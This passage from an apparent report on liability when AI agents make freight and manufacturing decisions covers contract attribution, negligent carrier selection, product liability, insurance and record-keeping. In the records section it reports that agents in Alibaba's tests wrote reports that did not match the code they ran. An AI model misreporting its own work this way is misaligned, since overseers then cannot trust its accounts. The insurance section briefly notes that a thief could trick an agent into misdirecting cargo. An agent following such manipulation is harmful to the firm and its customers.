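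Reviewers who use different information are more likely to catch different errors. In the X-ray experiments, the agents checked the code and logs, which complemented the person's check of the physical result. In Anthropic's shop, the supervising agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. At the paint factory, a second planner looking at the same screen would add less than a chemist who checks only the solvent grade.

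A stop control limits how far an error spreads. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a failure in which pricing software set thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. A rule that halts all price changes after a few implausible ones would act sooner than a person with an off-switch, who has to notice the problem first. An AI freight agent could have a similar rule for repeated diversions to the same port.

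In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe two dangerously interacting drugs together. Clinicians responded as intended in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Halting a freight agent can do similar damage if a shipment is already moving, so the firm has to decide beforehand where the goods will wait and who can release them.

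## Who is responsible when a delegated decision causes harm?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it has no money of its own. When a mistake gets past both the planner and the automatic stops, people and companies bear the loss. Contract law mainly determines who pays for an unwanted order. Liability for a crash usually depends mainly on negligence, and an injury from a substituted material usually comes under product liability.

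### An order nobody wanted

If the paint factory needs 4,000 litres of solvent and its agent orders 40,000, the legal starting point in most of the United States is that the factory has placed the order. This comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

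UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. Under the official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. In one of their examples, which is close to the factory's case, a computer reorders goods when stock data reach a set level, and the purchase order counts as the act of the computer's owner. Two electronic agents can also make a contract with each other. *Automated transaction*, the West Virginia Legislature's version of the rule, allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

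Under the Act, an individual customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and has gained nothing from them. The factory has no such right when its own agent orders the wrong quantity. It has to rely on any error-checking procedure it agreed with the supplier, or on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

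The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They also foresaw that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and later published a guide to it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. It covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models do. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the result was unexpected.

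It may be unclear who the user is when a fourth-party logistics (4PL) company runs the AI agent on the factory's behalf. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. It does not change the law of agency, so the logistics company could be the system's user and the factory could still be the buyer.

Attribution does not always mean that the factory has to pay. Under the Model Law's Article 8, which countries may leave out, the supplier cannot rely on the order if two conditions are met:

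- the factory could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order; and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory did not expect it.

A supplier that has delivered 4,000 litres a month for years, into a tank that holds 10,000, should probably have noticed the mistake. A new supplier without that history could insist on the sale. The factory might also fail the first condition if its agent had made the same mistake a month earlier and nobody had fixed it.

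In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view of attribution without any special law, in a small case about a misleading statement rather than an order. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on the airline's website was responsible for its own wrong information about refunds, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

### A price 250 times too high

The best-known ruling on mistake in contracts made between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the buy and sell orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. Over six days the list of offers shrank.

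B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever Quoine's exchange had too few offers to calculate a price from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the offers ran out, Quoine's system wrongly classified two customers as unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

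Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake. Under the law of mistake, much depends on what the other party knew, but a program had traded for B2C2. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority therefore asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that.

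The trial judge had found that the programmer chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and never thought a trade at that price was a real possibility. The majority upheld the contracts, and Quoine lost. The court considered only what the programmer knew up to the moment of each contract, so an email he sent the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown" did not help the exchange, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020). One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

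The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. The court called it significant that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* likewise ties the reasoning to programs that do only what the programmer told them to. If an agent orders ten times too much solvent, perhaps nobody at the vendor or the factory considered such an order. UNCITRAL discussed a rule on whose state of mind should count, including a suggestion to look at how someone designed the system and put it into operation, but left the matter to judges. Mance's test would be easier to use because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking when they set up the software.

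Quoine might have avoided the dispute if its contract had let it cancel trades at abnormal prices. It warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the warning was not part of its agreement with B2C2. That agreement described completed orders as irreversible. A freight contract could let either side cancel an automated booking within a day if the price is, for example, more than three times the recent average.

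### The crash in Illinois

In December 2025, US federal appeals courts were divided on whether a freight broker could be sued for choosing a dangerous trucking company. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* on May 14, 2026.

A Caribe Transport truck hit Shawn Montgomery's vehicle, which was stopped beside an Illinois highway, and badly injured him. C.H. Robinson, whose 4PL system appears earlier, had arranged the shipment as broker. Montgomery alleged that Caribe had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, with shortcomings in areas such as driver qualifications and maintenance (Moghaddam, 2026, *A review of Montgomery v Caribe Transport II, LLC et al*). Caribe operated nine trucks and had three reported crashes in the three months before the accident, according to Courthouse News Service's *Trucker gets Supreme Court support for injury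 suit against freight broker*.

Montgomery sued the driver, Caribe and the broker, C.H. Robinson. He first argued that Caribe was C.H. Robinson's agent, which would have made the broker liable for the driver's negligence. The lower courts rejected this because Caribe was an independent contractor, according to Oyez's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. He also claimed that C.H. Robinson had itself been negligent in hiring Caribe. The lower courts dismissed that claim too, holding that the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994 preempted it. The Act stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers, but makes an exception for their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles".

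The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act does not preempt a claim that a broker negligently hired a motor carrier to transport goods, because such a claim falls within the safety exception. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) summarises the Court's reasoning that requiring a broker to use ordinary care in choosing a carrier "concerns" motor vehicles. Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers* notes that the Court assumed, without deciding, that the Act would otherwise have blocked the claim.

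The Court sent the case back to the appeal court without finding C.H. Robinson negligent, and Montgomery still has to prove his claim under state law. Most states recognise a claim for negligently selecting a contractor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the details differ. In a 2026 case, a California court ruled for the broker XPO because state law has a strong presumption against such claims by a contractor's own employees. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, called the Montgomery case close. Hanson Bridgett (2026) reads his opinion as allowing brokers to argue that they vetted the carrier reasonably or that their choice did not cause the crash.

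Lost cargo may be treated differently. Moghaddam describes two rulings, from 2023 and 2025, in which a federal court in California held that the 1994 Act blocked negligent-hiring claims over stolen goods because theft does not concern motor vehicles. It is unclear whether those rulings still stand. A shipper whose cargo disappears can usually still sue the broker for breach of contract. The shipper can also claim against the carrier, which is generally liable for lost goods under another federal law, but a thief who posed as a carrier will not pay.

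### If software had chosen the carrier

The Montgomery decision did not concern software. The lawsuit dates from 2019, before brokers had AI agents, so everything in this part is inference.

The claim is about the broker's care in choosing, and a broker that lets an AI agent choose is still responsible for making that choice carefully. A court would probably look at how the broker selected, tested and supervised the agent, and what rules the broker gave it. The broker could not defend itself just by showing that no employee knew about Caribe's record, because negligence covers what a careful firm would have found out.

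The optimiser may well be the weak point. The cost formula described earlier adds up transport, delay and penalties, and a stranger on the highway appears in none of them. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a drifting barge, described negligence as failing to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a safer carrier costs $150 more per load, and the cheaper one adds a 2-in-100,000 chance of a crash that costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200, so by Hand's formula a careful broker pays the extra $150. An optimiser that leaves out the harm saves the $150 every time. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, but a jury could follow it easily enough if the software's log showed both prices and both safety records.

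Software could also raise the standard of care. The Court counted about 28,000 brokers and more than 780,000 carriers, and no employee can know every carrier. A program can check a carrier's public record in seconds before every booking, so a broker may find it harder to justify skipping the check. But a sensible rule that the software applied to every load would be good evidence of reasonable care.

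That rule is hard to write. Carriers with a conditional rating may legally operate, and most carriers have no rating, so accepting only "satisfactory" carriers would exclude most of the market. In June 2026 the brokers' trade association asked the federal regulator for uniform vetting rules and a way to identify high-risk carriers. Until those exist, a broker could have its agent reject carriers with certain violations, refer conditional ones to a person, and require a recent insurance check for the rest.

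### An injury from a substituted material

Suppose the paint factory switches to a solvent that its software proposed, and a house painter who uses the paint suffers nerve damage. In the EU, the painter would probably sue the paint maker under product liability law. The painter has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers a tin of paint sold before then. The new directive changes little about liability for the paint itself, but it clearly counts software, including AI, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

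The new rules also make some cases easier to prove. If the painter presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the painter shows that the defect or link is likely. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but the limit is up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which could matter if a solvent caused the injury.

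Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for work. The painter could therefore claim for nerve damage, but the factory could not use the Directive to recover the cost of a spoiled batch.

The painter might try to sue the software developer instead. The software is a product, but it is not a component of the paint, and the factory had a duty to test the solvent before selling it. The developer would argue that the factory's decision caused the injury. It might also argue that it supplied only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes,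 and one reader had a painful reaction. That ruling applied the old directive, and a court might treat an AI tool differently. A claim by the man who ate sodium bromide after consulting a chatbot would also have raised the question of whether the developer supplied a product or only information.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The paint maker would struggle to use this defence if its own AI model had flagged the solvent as toxic, even though such models raise many false alarms. A firm that overrules a warning should therefore record the test or expert opinion it relied on.

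EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. National laws will differ, because countries have some freedom to remove the defence based on scientific knowledge. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there would mostly have to rely on the old rules until it acts, since a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

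In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a product departs from its intended design. If the problem is a badly chosen ingredient, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed or whether the warnings were adequate, which is closer to a negligence test. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

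### How contracts move the loss

An injured person who is not party to a contract can still sue, even if the contract decides which company finally pays. According to the law firm McCarter & English, shippers commonly protect themselves by overseeing their brokers, vetting carriers, buying insurance and requiring indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). The firm adds that the Montgomery ruling did not directly concern shippers, who already faced negligent-selection claims.

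Software contracts usually favor the vendor over the firm using the software. They often limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, such as those from a stopped production line. The Model Law does not affect the firm's claims against the vendor, so they depend on what the contract allows.

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company pays a vendor $120,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent picks a carrier whose truck injures someone. A court awards $5 million and holds the carrier and the logistics company each liable for the full amount. The carrier has only the $750,000 of insurance that US law requires for ordinary freight. The vendor pays no more than $120,000, even if its software was entirely at fault. The logistics company must pay the remaining $4.13 million.

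Even if the carrier has promised to indemnify the logistics company in full, the company can recover only what the carrier is able to pay. The Congressional Research Service cites an industry figure that 91.5% of US carriers operate ten or fewer trucks.

A large customer can negotiate a higher liability cap, especially for injuries and for breaches of an agreed guardrail. Smaller firms may have to accept the vendor's terms, in which case they should give the agent less authority. UNCITRAL encourages businesses to specify in their contracts who the agent's actions are attributed to and how unexpected actions are handled. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for the European Law Institute, which has not yet adopted them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

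### What insurers exclude

The logistics company's insurance policies determine whether it can pass the $4.13 million on to an insurer. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion to general liability policies for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the industry, wrote the exclusion, and each insurer chooses whether to use it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm that bought cover years ago could therefore have lost part of it at the last renewal.

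Older exclusions can also limit coverage. The vendor's professional policy often excludes bodily injury, so it might not pay for a crash. Many general liability policies now exclude claims about PFAS, so a firm that replaces one coolant with another could be uninsured for those claims. The Institute Cargo Clauses exclude loss caused by delay, even when an insured event caused the delay, so the cargo policy may pay nothing if the agent picks a slow route and the goods spoil.

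Marine policies also commonly exclude losses caused by using a computer to inflict harm. That exclusion should not apply to an agent's accidental error. It is less clear whether it applies when a thief tricks the agent into sending a container to the wrong address. A firm should ask its insurer about such cases before it allows an agent to book shipments.

### What to record

After a crash or an injury, the parties will argue about what the software did and who could have stopped it. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information that makes automated contracting easier to trace, but warns that an outside provider may not make them available. The firm should therefore secure access to the logs in its contract with the provider and keep its own copy.

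| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Data the software received, with times | Whether the safety rating or tank reading was wrong or out of date |
| Options it rejected, with costs and reasons | Whether a safer carrier or a tested solvent was available, and at what price |
| Versions of the model, instructions and optimiser | Whether an update caused the error, and who made it |
| Limits in force at the time | Whether the agent stayed within its authority, and who set the limits |
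| The approver, what the screen displayed and for how long | Whether the person could have noticed the error |

Rejected options are the easiest part of a decision to leave unrecorded. US freight brokers must keep a record of each transaction for three years, but it doesn't have to list the carriers they rejected. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document their vetting and set a reasonable policy for selecting carriers.

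A language model's own explanation cannot replace these records. In Alibaba's tests, described earlier, agents wrote reports that did not match the code they had run. Running the case again may not help either, because the model can give a different answer and the vendor may have withdrawn that version. The firm has to save the original inputs and outputs for a long time, as Montgomery's case was still going seven years after he filed it.

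Detailed logs can also help a claimant, whose lawyer can usually obtain them. But keeping fewer records to avoid this would make it hard for a firm to prove that its vetting was reasonable, and a court can penalize a firm that destroys evidence after it expects a lawsuit.

### Does a nominal approver take the blame?

The most disputed entry in the log is the approver's name. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

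A freight planner who has to clear 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each, and automation bias makes the planner more likely to approve a bad one. The planner did not choose the model, write the cost formula or decide what the screen displays. If an approved proposal leads to a truck crash, the company could easily blame the planner, whose name is on the approval in the log.

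The company would normally still pay the damages, because employers are generally liable for what employees do at work. The planner could lose their job or professional licence and, in a serious case, be prosecuted. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators blamed her for looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their growing complacency.

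The case supports both sides. Uber designed a job that required a person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and the driver bore the criminal blame. But she could have braked, and her job was to watch the road.

Defenders of named approval reply that responsibility disappears when no named person approves a decision. The vendor can blame the data, the data supplier can blame the settings, and the managers can blame the vendor. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Requiring a signature also gives the signer a reason to check the decision closely and the authority to refuse it, as it does for an airline dispatcher.

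That reply is convincing only when the signer can refuse in practice. A dispatcher has training, information about the flight and legal authority to stop it, whereas a planner with one minute per proposal can do little more than click a button. British banking rules offer a better model for the planner's company because they hold responsible people who have the power to change how the work is done. Since 2016 the rules have made named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there.

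A logistics company could do the same by naming the manager who sets the agent's limits and decides how many proposals each planner reviews. At the paint factory, the chemist would be responsible for testing the solvent and the planner for comparing its grade with the recipe, provided that each has the time and authority to say no. The log can help show whether they do. If a planner has approved thousands of proposals in a few seconds each and never refused one, the approvals are probably a formality, and a court could treat them as evidence against the company that relied on them.
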